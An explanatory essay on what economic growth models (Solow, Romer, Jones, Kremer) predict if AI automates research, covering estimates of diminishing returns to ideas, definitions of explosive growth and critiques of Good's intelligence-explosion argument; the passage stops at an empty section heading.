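# What standard growth models predict if AI automates research

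## How economists explain growth

Economic growth is the rise over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually measure it by gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of a country's yearly output, and divide by population to compare living standards. They use growth theory to explain why GDP per person keeps rising and what determines how fast it rises. Growth models are small systems of equations that link output to workers, machines and technology. In the newer models, the technology itself comes from people who do research and find new ideas. If artificial intelligence (AI) took over that research, the same equations would give a different path for output, and economists disagree about how different.

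### Two per cent a year

Economists usually start with the American record because it is so steady. US GDP per person rose nearly seventeen-fold, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, according to *The Facts of Economic Growth*, a survey by the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones. That is around 2 per cent a year. The Great Depression and the wartime rebound are clearly visible in the series, but *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, still treats 2 per cent as a good description of the whole period. The rate depends slightly on the starting year. Using the historian Angus Maddison's GDP estimates, the blog Nintil gets 1.95 per cent from 1870 and 1.76 per cent from 1800.

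Growth compounds, so small differences in the growth rate become large differences in the level over time. A quantity that grows by g per cent a year doubles in roughly 70/g years. Income per person therefore doubles every 35 years at 2 per cent growth and every 70 years at 1 per cent. If US income per person had grown at 1 per cent a year since 1870, it would have been less than $13,000 in 2014. The same rule converts a doubling time into a growth rate. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) applies it to Moore's law, under which the density of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, and gets a growth rate of 70/2, or 35 per cent a year.

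Steady growth of 2 per cent a year is recent. According to figures in Bradford DeLong's textbook chapter *The Reality of Economic Growth*, world output per person grew at perhaps 0.15 per cent a year between 1500 and 1800, a rate at which doubling takes more than four centuries. It then grew at roughly 1 per cent a year in the nineteenth century and about 2 per cent in the twentieth. In the United States, however, growth has not sped up since 1870, even though electricity, the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet all arrived in that time. Jones suggests that a major new technology every few decades may have kept growth from falling. Anyone who expects AI to raise the growth rate therefore has to explain why its effect would differ from that of earlier technologies such as electricity.

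### Workers, machines and everything else

Most growth models begin with a production function, an equation that gives output for any combination of inputs. A common one, the Cobb–Douglas function, reads

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity, or TFP: output per unit of combined labour and capital. If two countries have the same workers and the same machines and one of them produces 10 per cent more, its TFP is 10 per cent higher.

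The exponents are elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1 per cent. Here the elasticity of output with respect to capital is one third, so 1 per cent more machines, with the same workers, raises output by about 0.33 per cent.

Economists can estimate these exponents from the national accounts. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital. Of every $100 the economy produces, about $67 goes to labour and $33 to capital. If markets are competitive, firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, and the shares equal the exponents.

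Economists can therefore divide growth among its causes, using a method that Robert Solow of MIT made standard in the 1950s. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, the capital stock by 3 per cent and hours worked by 1 per cent. Capital accounts for a third of 3, or 1 point, and labour for two thirds of 1, or 0.67. The remaining 1.33 points are TFP growth. Economists don't observe TFP directly. They calculate it as a residual, so it includes better technology, better management, workers moving to jobs that suit them, and any error in measuring the other numbers.

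For the United States since the 1950s, Jones splits the 2 per cent growth of GDP per person as follows.

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| TFP | 1.3 |
| Education | 0.5 |
| Larger fraction of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Capital relative to output | 0.0 |

The education figure comes from multiplying the rise in average schooling, just under a year per decade, by the increase in a worker's productivity from each extra year, about 6 per cent.

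Capital contributes zero in Jones's accounting because he measures it by its ratio to output, which has hardly changed. The stock of machines grew because output grew, so this type of accounting attributes the extra machines to whatever raised output. This also makes TFP's contribution look larger. Jones's 1.3 points correspond to about 0.9 in the simpler sum above, which counts capital separately and gives it a weight of one third.

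TFP has also grown less steadily than income. In the official US figures that Jones reports, it grew by 1.1 per cent a year in private business from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 per cent from 2003 to 2022. In manufacturing, where output is easiest to measure, the rate fell from 1.6 to 0.4 per cent.

### Why more machines are not enough

The leading growth models of the 1940s, by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, assumed that each unit of output needs a fixed amount of capital. In these models, a country with workers to spare could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate and using the savings to build more machines. Solow (1987), in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, recalled that this had sounded implausible to him, though he could no longer remember exactly why.

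Solow's model, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), keeps a fixed saving rate and assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling both workers and machines doubles output. But it lets firms vary the number of machines per worker, which leads to diminishing returns. A second computer on the same desk, for example, adds less than the first. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, doubling the machines for the same workforce raises output by 26 per cent, and doubling output takes eight times as many machines.

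Machines also wear out, and the more there are, the more need replacing each year. Suppose an economy with a constant workforce and constant technology invests 20 per cent of its output each year and loses 5 per cent of its machines. While machines are few, investment exceeds wear and the stock of machines grows. But each addition brings less extra output, and so less extra investment, while the investment needed for replacement keeps rising. When the stock reaches four times annual output, 20 per cent of output is just enough to replace 5 per cent of the stock, and growth stops. If the economy then invests 40 per cent of its output, growth resumes until the stock is eight times annual output, at which point output is 41 per cent higher than before.

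A higher saving rate raises the level of output but speeds up growth only temporarily. Solow found that the permanent growth rate of output per worker depends entirely on "technological progress in the broadest sense".

The severity of diminishing returns depends on how easily one input can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines. The Cobb–Douglas function fixes it at one, but the economist Alwyn Young has estimated it at about 0.4 to 0.5. At 0.5, a 10 per cent rise in relative wages leads firms to use only about 5 per cent more machines per worker. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites Young's estimate in support of its own, more detailed model.

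Lowering the elasticity from one to 0.5 changes the answer a great deal. If the capital share starts at one third and the number of machines doubles, output rises by 26 per cent in the Cobb–Douglas case, where the elasticity is one. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by only 20 per cent, and the capital share drops to 20 per cent because the return on each machine falls by more than half. Even with unlimited machines, output would never rise by more than half. The Cobb–Douglas case has no such ceiling, though each extra machine adds less output than the last. Whenever the elasticity is below one, a shortage of either input limits output, however plentiful the other is.

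### Why ideas are different

In Solow's model, lasting growth requires rising TFP, but the model does not explain why TFP rises. Paul Romer explained the rise as the result of deliberate research, and shared the 2018 Nobel prize for this work. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) describes technology as an input that is "nonrival" and "partially excludable".

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Machines and surgeons' time are rival, but ideas are not. In *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's research, Jones (2019) gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, one of Romer's favourites. This solution of salts, minerals and a little sugar saves children who would otherwise die of diarrhoea. Each packet of salts can treat only one child, but the recipe can be used to treat any number. Ideas can still be excludable, meaning that others can be kept from using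 them. A patent or a trade secret can do this for some years, but excludability depends on the law and on the owner, whereas ideas are non-rival by nature.

Romer applied an old argument about factories to growth. A firm that wants to double its output of an antibiotic can build a second laboratory with the same equipment and ingredients and equally good chemists. It does not have to discover the antibiotic again, so doubling the rival inputs alone is enough to double output. If the firm's knowledge improves as well, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. In symbols, if X stands for all the rival inputs and F for the production function, F(A, 2X) = 2Y, while F(2A, 2X) is greater than 2Y.

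How much greater depends on how ideas enter the equation. In the Cobb–Douglas formula above, where output is proportional to A, the numbers are these:

| What doubles | Output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | × 1.26 | × 1.26 |
| Machines and workers | × 2 | × 1 |
| Machines, workers and technology | × 4 | × 2 |

In the last row there are twice as many workers, and each still produces twice as much because they can all use the same ideas without dividing them up. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the amount per person. In Jones's example, one more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet could make everyone who had a computer more productive.

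Non-rivalry also makes it hard to explain who pays for research. With constant returns to labour and capital, paying each what it adds to output gives two thirds of output to labour and one third to capital, leaving nothing for inventors. In Romer's model, patents reward inventors with market power. The exclusive right to produce with their invention lets them charge more than the cost of production. Others still benefit from an invention without paying for it, so the market puts too little talent into research. The model also needs an equation for how many new ideas a given research effort yields, and Romer's original equation fits the data badly.

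### Balanced growth

When the two theories are combined, better ideas lead to more machines. If TFP grows by 1.33 per cent a year, output per worker rises, and part of the extra output goes into new machines. Those machines raise output further, with an elasticity of one third. Eventually, machines per worker and output per worker grow at the same rate, g, which must satisfy g = 1.33 + g/3, so g = 2 per cent. Machines still have diminishing returns, but better technology offsets them each year.

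Economists call this state a balanced growth path. Output, capital and technology each grow at a constant rate, and the ratio of capital to output stays the same. If the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year as well, total output and total capital both grow by 3 per cent, as in the accounting example earlier.

Long-run growth in the United States resembles a balanced growth path. Jones warns against taking the resemblance too literally, because some of that growth came from changes that cannot continue forever. Schooling per person has nearly stopped rising, and the share of people who work has an upper limit. A model with a true balanced growth path needs a source of growth that does not run out.

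### The input that does not multiply

Capital grows almost automatically with income, since a richer economy that saves the same fraction of its output buys more machines. For most of history, population also grew with income. More food supported more people, who had more ideas. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, argues that labour, capital and technology all increased as a result of rising output over the past 10,000 years, and that this helps explain why world growth accelerated.

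The demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grow rich, broke that link. Women in high-income countries now have 1.7 children on average, Jones reports, but a population needs slightly more than two to keep its size. Extra income can still draw people from other work into research, but once the share of people doing research levels off, the number of researchers can grow no faster than the population.

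A machine that could do research would not be subject to that limit. Firms could build it out of current output, as they build other machines, and its ideas would be as non-rival as human ones. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, even after 150 years at roughly 2 per cent a year.

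## How research effort turns into new ideas

Romer's theory explains why firms pay for research. To predict growth, economists also need to know how many ideas that research yields and whether ideas become harder to find as technology advances. They model both with one equation, the idea production function. Much of the disagreement about research and growth is over the value of one of its exponents.

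### The idea production function

The equation reads

new ideas per year = S^λ × A^(1 − β)

where S is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and A is technology, the same A that stood for TFP in the production function. New ideas are the yearly additions to A. (The full equation also has a constant in front, which only sets the units.)

The exponent λ (lambda) sets the parallelization penalty. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a year. If λ is 0.5, they find only 41 per cent more, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, as when ten laboratories race to develop the same vaccine.

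The other exponent, β (beta), measures diminishing returns to ideas. Existing knowledge can make research easier, as calculus did for physics, and economists call this "standing on the shoulders of giants". It can also make research harder, because the easy discoveries are gone, and they call that "fishing out". The value of β sums up the two effects. Suppose technology has doubled and the number of researchers has stayed the same:

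| β | New ideas per year | Growth rate of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 2 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | unchanged | × 0.50 |
| 3.1 | × 0.23 | × 0.12 |

The last column comes from dividing both sides of the equation by A:

growth rate of technology = S^λ / A^β

When β is 0.5, researchers still benefit from earlier discoveries. If the stock of ideas doubles, the same number of researchers will find 41 per cent more ideas a year. But because the stock is now twice as large, its percentage growth rate falls. Growth economists focus on that rate, so they describe any β above zero as diminishing returns.

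### Romer's model and Jones's

In Romer's 1990 model, λ is 1 and β is zero, so technology drops out of the right-hand side and the growth rate depends only on the number of researchers. If 100,000 researchers produce technology growth of 1 per cent a year, 200,000 will produce 2 per cent, and either rate will continue for ever. Romer considered whether research opportunities might run out, but saw no sign of it in recent history.

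Romer's equation is hard to reconcile with the American record. US investment in research and other intellectual property, adjusted for wages, has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, as Ekerdt and Wu note in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024). Under Romer's equation, that increase would have raised a growth rate of 1 per cent to 23 per cent. By most measures, TFP growth has instead stayed flat or declined.

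Charles Jones changed the equation in 1995 by letting β be greater than zero. A fixed number of researchers then produces slower and slower growth. If technology starts out growing at 1 per cent a year and β is 3.1, the rate halves after 32 years and falls to a quarter of a per cent after 97. Technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero. The economy needs ever more researchers to hold that rate steady.

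The formula for the growth rate gives the number required. Let research effort grow at a rate g_S and technology at a rate g_A. The numerator, S^λ, then grows at λ × g_S, and the denominator, A^β, grows at β × g_A. The growth rate of technology is constant only if the two are equal, so

g_A = (λ/β) × g_S = r × g_S

In the long run, technology grows at r times the growth rate of research effort, where r, the returns to research, is λ divided by β. If technology grows faster than this, the denominator grows faster than the numerator, and growth slows towards the long-run rate. Growth speeds up towards the same rate if technology starts out growing more slowly.

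An r of 0.32, the value used below, gives numbers close to the American ones. A 23-fold rise since the 1930s is roughly 4 per cent a year, and 0.32 times 4 per cent is about 1.3 per cent.

The same formula gives a gloomy forecast for an economy that relies on human researchers, because their number can't outgrow the population for ever. If both grew by 1 per cent a year, technology would grow by about 0.3 per cent a year, and if the population stayed constant, technological growth would slow towards zero. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research produces all the growth, but population growth, which the model takes as given, determines the long-run rate.

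Romer's case is also mathematically fragile because it requires β to be exactly zero. With a fixed number of researchers, growth fades if β is even slightly above zero and keeps accelerating if β is slightly below zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls Romer's case a knife-edge. Economists therefore now try to measure the size of β as well as its sign.

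### Measuring research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the most influential measurements of research productivity, which it defines as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. This ratio is constant in Romer's model. In Jones's model, if λ is 1, it equals A^(−β), so it falls by β per cent whenever technology improves by 1 per cent. Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology therefore gives an estimate of β.

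A headcount of researchers doesn't fully measure research effort, because research also uses equipment and materials, and researchers differ widely in skill. Bloom and his coauthors instead divide research spending by the average earnings of college graduates. By this measure, a firm that spends $10 million on research when graduates earn an average of $100,000 has 100 "effective researchers", however it divides the money between salaries and equipment.

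Computer chips are their clearest example. Under Moore's law, the density of transistors grew by a steady 35 per cent a year, so any change in research productivity must come from the number of researchers. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) draws on the research spending of more than 35 companies. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, which do much else besides chips, it counts only the share of spending that matches the share of their patents concerning semiconductors. It finds that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over four decades that is a rise of nearly 7 per cent a year, and 7 divided by 35 gives a β of 0.2.

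For the whole economy, they measured new ideas by US TFP growth in each decade from the 1930s, and research effort by national investment in intellectual property. This gives a β of about 3.1. They also tried other measures of effort. The number of US researchers followed nearly the same path as the spending series. They then counted researchers in all the rich countries of the OECD, because American firms use foreign ideas too. That number has grown 3.4-fold since 1981. With these broader counts, research productivity fell by about as much or more.

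Bloom and his coauthors compared the growth of each crop's yield per acre with public and private research on that crop. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. In medicine, they counted new drugs approved by the US regulator. Research effort rose ninefold from 1970, while approvals per effective researcher fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then recovered to a fifth of the 1970 level by 2014. They concede that this count gives minor and major drugs the same weight, so they also compared death rates from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific articles on those diseases.

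The table gives results from the appendix, in which Bloom and colleagues assume that researchers' wages rose 1 percentage point a year faster than those of college graduates in general. That assumption lowers β for the economy from 3.1 to 2.5. Each crop has two figures, one based on a narrower count of the relevant research and one on a wider count.

| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity (%) | β |
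|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| TFP in US agriculture | 1970–2007 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 8.9 or 5.2 | 6.4 or 3.8 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 6.3 or 3.4 | 5.5 or 2.9 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 5.1 or 2.3 | 5.7 or 2.6 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 2.4 or −2.3 | 1.8 or −1.7 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet β for chips is less than a tenth as large. This is because chip density rose far more with each halving of research productivity than the economy's TFP did. Cotton is the exception to the article's claim that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look", since research productivity in cotton rose on one of the two counts.

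A low β gives a high r. If λ is 1, r is about 5 for chips, and a permanent doubling of chip research would eventually raise density 32-fold. Comparing this figure with the one for the economy requires care, because 1 per cent more transistors on a chip is worth much less than 1 per cent more of everything. But the differences between fields matter if progress in one field speeds up research in others, as in the many-sector model in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). For AI software, where researchers have made separate estimates, Cunningham and colleagues likewise report no sign of a β below zero.

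### What a doubling of researchers achieves

For the economy as a whole, a β of 3.1 with λ at 1 gives an r of 0.32. Suppose the number of researchers doubles overnight and stays at twice what it would otherwise have been. Technology is eventually 2^0.32 = 1.25 times as high as on its old path. If technology was growing at 1 per cent a year before the change, it moves to the higher path as follows.

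| Years after the doubling | Growth rate of technology (%) | Technology relative to its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | same |
| 10 | 1.6 | 8% higher |
| 25 | 1.3 | 15% higher |
| 50 | 1.1 | 21% higher |
| 100 | 1.0 | 24% higher |

Growth doubles at first because twice as many researchers are working with the same technology. As technology rises above its old path, further improvements become harder, and growth returns to 1 per cent. Output per worker ends up more than 25 per cent higher, because better technology also brings more machines. With the capital share of one third used earlier, the increase is about 40 per cent.

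A hundredfold increase in researchers works the same way. Technology eventually reaches 100^0.32 = 4.4 times its old path, and growth again returns to 1 per cent. At that rate, technology would take more than a century to grow 4.4-fold. The long-run rate depends on how fast research effort grows, so a single jump of any size doesn't change it.

How quickly the gain arrives depends on λ and β separately. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, the hundredfold increase lifts technology to 2.9 times its old path within ten years. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1.55, r and the eventual gain are the same, but technology reaches only 1.7 times its old path in ten years. Historical data on the whole economy don't distinguish these cases well, because when research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, any pair of exponents with the same ratio fits equally well. The estimate also rests on a 23-fold rise over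 some eighty years, so a hundredfold jump is well outside the range of the data.

### More products to improve

The fall in research productivity need not mean that ideas are harder to find. In the late 1990s, Alwyn Young, Peter Howitt and other economists built models in which the number of different products grows along with the economy. If an economy goes from 1,000 researchers and 100 products to 10,000 researchers and 1,000 products, each product still has ten researchers and improves as fast as before, so the economy also grows as fast as before. Research productivity, measured as aggregate growth divided by the total number of researchers, falls by nine tenths, although no single product has become harder to improve.

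These models predict different effects from a permanent rise in the fraction of people doing research. If the number of products grows in proportion to the population, the rise puts more researchers on each product and permanently raises the growth rate. In Jones's model, it raises the growth rate only temporarily.

Data on single products can distinguish the two kinds of model, which is largely why Bloom and colleagues studied chips and corn. In the rival models, the number of researchers per product should stay roughly constant wherever progress is steady, but in chips it rose 18-fold. Results for individual firms also count against the rival models, with β between 0.8 and 1.7 depending on the measure of firm growth.

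This is good evidence against the simplest version of the rival models, but weaker evidence against a mixed version, in which each line of research becomes less productive over time while researchers keep opening new ones. Corn and transistors have long records because they are old lines of research, so their productivity may have fallen further than average. Research productivity also falls in data on the whole economy, which include the new lines, but the growing number of products could partly explain that fall.

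### How to count an idea

Bloom and his coauthors count proportional improvements, so by their measure a researcher who raises chip density from 1,000 to 1,010 contributes as much as one who raises it from 1 million to 1.01 million. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on an early version of the article, asks why proportional improvement should be the benchmark.

For chips, the choice of measure matters a great deal. If transistor density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about 3 million-fold. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher rose by a factor of more than 100,000. It may therefore seem odd to say that their productivity fell.

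It makes sense to count research gains in percentages because growth is itself a proportional measure. To keep incomes growing at 2 per cent, the economy needs proportional gains, so forecasting growth requires knowing how much research each of those gains will take. The idea production function also describes both absolute and percentage gains. When β is between 0 and 1, as it is for chips, each researcher adds more in absolute terms but less in percentage terms as technology advances. When β is above 1, both fall. Estimates for the whole economy are well above 1, so the decline there doesn't depend on counting in percentages.

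*Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review for the OECD, finds considerable agreement that, measured this way, constant research effort does not bring constant proportional gains. Economists disagree more about the cause. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, argues that markets have become worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity. That could explain part of the weakness in TFP, which reflects an idea only once firms use it widely. If so, the estimate of 3.1 overstates how hard ideas are to find. The argument is less convincing for chips, because transistor density is a property of the product itself and kept doubling on schedule while the number of researchers multiplied.

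### Less able researchers

Ekerdt and Wu accept that research productivity has fallen, but they attribute much of the fall to a decline in researchers' average ability. The share of the US workforce in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, the newcomers were less able on average, so total research ability grew more slowly than the number of researchers. This effect ends when the share stops rising, whereas the diminishing returns represented by β are permanent. Earlier estimates of β treated the entire decline as diminishing returns.

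Nobody observes research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. Their main source is a US survey of college graduates from 1992 to 2017. They count scientists and engineers who report doing research and development as researchers. People who moved out of research earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin of leaving are less able than the average researcher. Ekerdt and Wu combine the survey with census data back to 1960 and estimate a model in which people choose whether to go to college and whether to do research.

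They conclude that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, mostly because college education expanded. The fraction of graduates who become researchers declined, which by itself slightly raised the average. They also cite evidence from Denmark, where the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after a 2002 reform expanded PhD places.

With this correction, long-run growth in a broad class of models is 1.85 times as high as without it. In Jones's 1995 model, it rises by 0.5 percentage points, from about 0.6 to about 1.1 per cent a year. The result depends on treating earnings as a guide to research ability and on assuming that ability is log-normally distributed. Data on people changing jobs make the result less dependent on the second assumption, but they begin only in the 1990s, so the model extrapolates for the three decades before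 that.

Bloom and his coauthors added the extra percentage point of wage growth in their appendix because college graduates may have become less talented on average as more people went to college. Ekerdt and Wu's figure of a 49 per cent fall over 57 years works out to about 1.2 per cent a year, so this rough correction was nearly the right size by their estimate. Yet it lowered β by only a fifth, from 3.1 to 2.5, while a factor of 1.85 means cutting β almost in half. The results probably differ because the corrections apply to different rates of decline. Taking 1.2 points off a decline of 5 per cent a year changes little, but taking it off a decline of around 2.6 per cent, which the factor of 1.85 implies, removes nearly half.

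The value of r therefore depends on both the research series and the correction. A β of 2.5 gives an r of 0.40, so permanently doubling the number of researchers, with their ability held constant, eventually raises technology by 32 per cent, and a hundredfold increase raises it by a factor of 6.3. If the full factor of 1.85 applied to the original r of 0.32, r would be 0.59, and the same increases would raise technology by about 50 per cent and by a factor of about 15.

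## What explosive growth means

By the estimates above, a hundredfold increase in researchers would eventually make technology roughly 4 to 15 times as good, but would not permanently raise growth. Some writers would call that an explosion. Others reserve the word for growth that never settles down. At least four outcomes go by the name:

| Outcome | Growth rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | Rises, then returns to its old value | Output rises tenfold in eight years, then grows at 2% a year again |
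| Higher constant growth | Rises once and stays there | Growth moves from 2% to 30% a year for good |
| Explosive growth | Keeps rising | Growth is 2% a year now, 4% in a century, 8% in two |
| Finite-time singularity | Rises without limit before a definite date | Output becomes infinite in year 500 |

Many authors define an explosion by its speed alone. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the term for any year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent. "Tenfold growth" is a clearer name, since 30 per cent is about ten times today's rate. All four outcomes can reach that speed. Output that rises tenfold in eight years grows at 33 per cent a year over that period, even if growth then drops back to 2 per cent. The paper describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year to around 40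 per cent, the rate at which computing capacity improves.

Growth theorists call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising, however low the rate is at first.

### Solving the growth equation

With a fixed number of researchers, the idea production function reduces to

dA/dt = c × A^(1 − β)

where dA/dt is the yearly increase in technology, A. In units that make A equal to 1 at the start, c is the initial growth rate. Dividing both sides by A^(1 − β) and integrating over time gives, for any β other than zero,

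A^β = 1 + β × c × t

The solution depends on the sign of β.

- **β above zero.** A = (1 + βct)^(1/β). Technology improves for ever, but its growth rate, c/(1 + βct), falls towards zero. If β is 1, technology gains the same absolute amount every year.
- **β equal to zero.** A = e^(ct). This is exponential growth at the constant rate c.
- **β below zero.** A = 1/(1 − |β|ct)^(1/|β|), where |β| is β without its minus sign. The bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(|β| × c), and at that date A is infinite.

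If technology starts out growing at 2 per cent a year, the results are as follows.

| β | Growth rate after 100 years | Technology after 100 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.3% | × 1.9 | Growth fades |
| 1 | 0.7% | × 3 | Growth fades |
| 0 | 2% | × 7.4 | Growth stays at 2% |
| −0.1 | 2.5% | × 9.3 | Infinite after 500 years |
| −1 | – | – | Already infinite after 50 years |

None of the previous section's estimates for whole economies put β below zero. But those estimates describe research by people, whose number does not depend on technology. If better technology also brings more research effort, the extra effort offsets some of the diminishing returns. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the simplest case, in which research effort rises in proportion to A. The exponent on A then becomes 1 + λ − β, so β − λ replaces β in the solution.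 This overall β can be negative even though ideas are getting harder to find. Its sign depends on which tasks machines take over.

If β is negative, the singularity could be centuries away or only years away. With β at −0.1 and initial growth of 2 per cent, it is 500 years away. The growth rate at any moment is 1 divided by |β| times the years remaining, so growth is still only 4 per cent after 250 years and doesn't reach 30 per cent until year 467. If a quantity instead starts out tripling every year, a continuous growth rate of 110 per cent, the same β makes it infinite after about 9 years. By year 8 it has already grown more than a billionfold.

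### Accelerating without reaching infinity

If growth accelerates at all in this equation, A reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this happens because the equation makes the yearly increase a power of A. If the increase is instead A × log A, the growth rate rises forever but A never reaches infinity. This could happen if each researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, and a small amount of duplicated research could push growth out of that range.

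Ord's stronger argument is that an AI system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help build its successor, whereas in a differential equation every improvement immediately speeds up the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, and a singularity is impossible because each cycle adds a finite amount, however large.

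In a 1985 model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After that, just under four years in, growth stops accelerating and speed doubles every month.

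Ord thinks AI could plausibly follow a path of this kind, with a period of acceleration, then fast exponential growth, then a plateau. The mathematics is sound, but how far generation times can fall is an empirical question. A short run of data also cannot identify the path. If monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent kept rising in the same pattern, the quantity would be finite at every date, even though the early data may look like the approach to a singularity.

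### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument that AI research would set off an explosion is older than these models. The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
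3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.
5. There would therefore "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

Good left the fourth step implicit, but the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells it out in *The Singularity*. If people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine can design something more intelligent than anything people could design, and so more intelligent than itself. Chalmers notes that this requires intelligence to be a quantity that can be compared between systems.

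Given such a machine, the third step follows almost by definition, but the fifth doesn't follow from the fourth. Suppose the first successor is 10 per cent better than the original, the next 5 per cent better than that, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, yet all the improvements together come to 21 per cent. Or suppose each machine adds the same absolute amount, as when β is 1. Machines then improve without limit, but their growth rate falls towards zero. Good needed a further premise about how quickly returns diminish to conclude that there would be an explosion.

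Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, disputes it. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his argument, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

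This evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale used to measure ability. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, so when ratings rise linearly, those odds rise exponentially. Thorstad's examples still show that large gains in hardware need not bring large gains in every measure of ability, which is enough to put "unquestionably" in doubt.

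Good's claim is easier to defend if "explosive" refers to speed. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) defines it as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Machines that could do research cheaply and in large numbers might cause such a burst even with diminishing returns to research, because a large jump in research effort temporarily raises growth. Good also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought it "odds on" that it did not.

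### Accelerating growth in the past

Some economists argue that explosive growth has already happened, over many thousands of years. World population grew faster as it became larger, at least until the 1960s. These figures come from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*:

| Year | World population (millions) | Growth over the following period (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 |
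| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 |

Michael Kremer explains the acceleration with the loop already described, from food to people to ideas. In his model, each person has the same chance of inventing something and ideas are non-rival, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. As technology improves, population grows until income per person returns to the level that keeps population steady. If land has a one-third share of output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports 3 per cent more people. Population therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which is the equation above with an overall β of −1.

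Kremer regressed population growth on population size, using 37 periods going back a million years. Each extra billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher, and population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates.

Kremer also had evidence that does not depend on ancient population counts. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. Larger regions had more people, so his model predicts that they would develop faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is their order by area, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the chance of getting all five in the right order at random at 1 in 120. Still, these are only five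 cases, and the regions differed in the quality of their land as well as its area.

### How the loop broke

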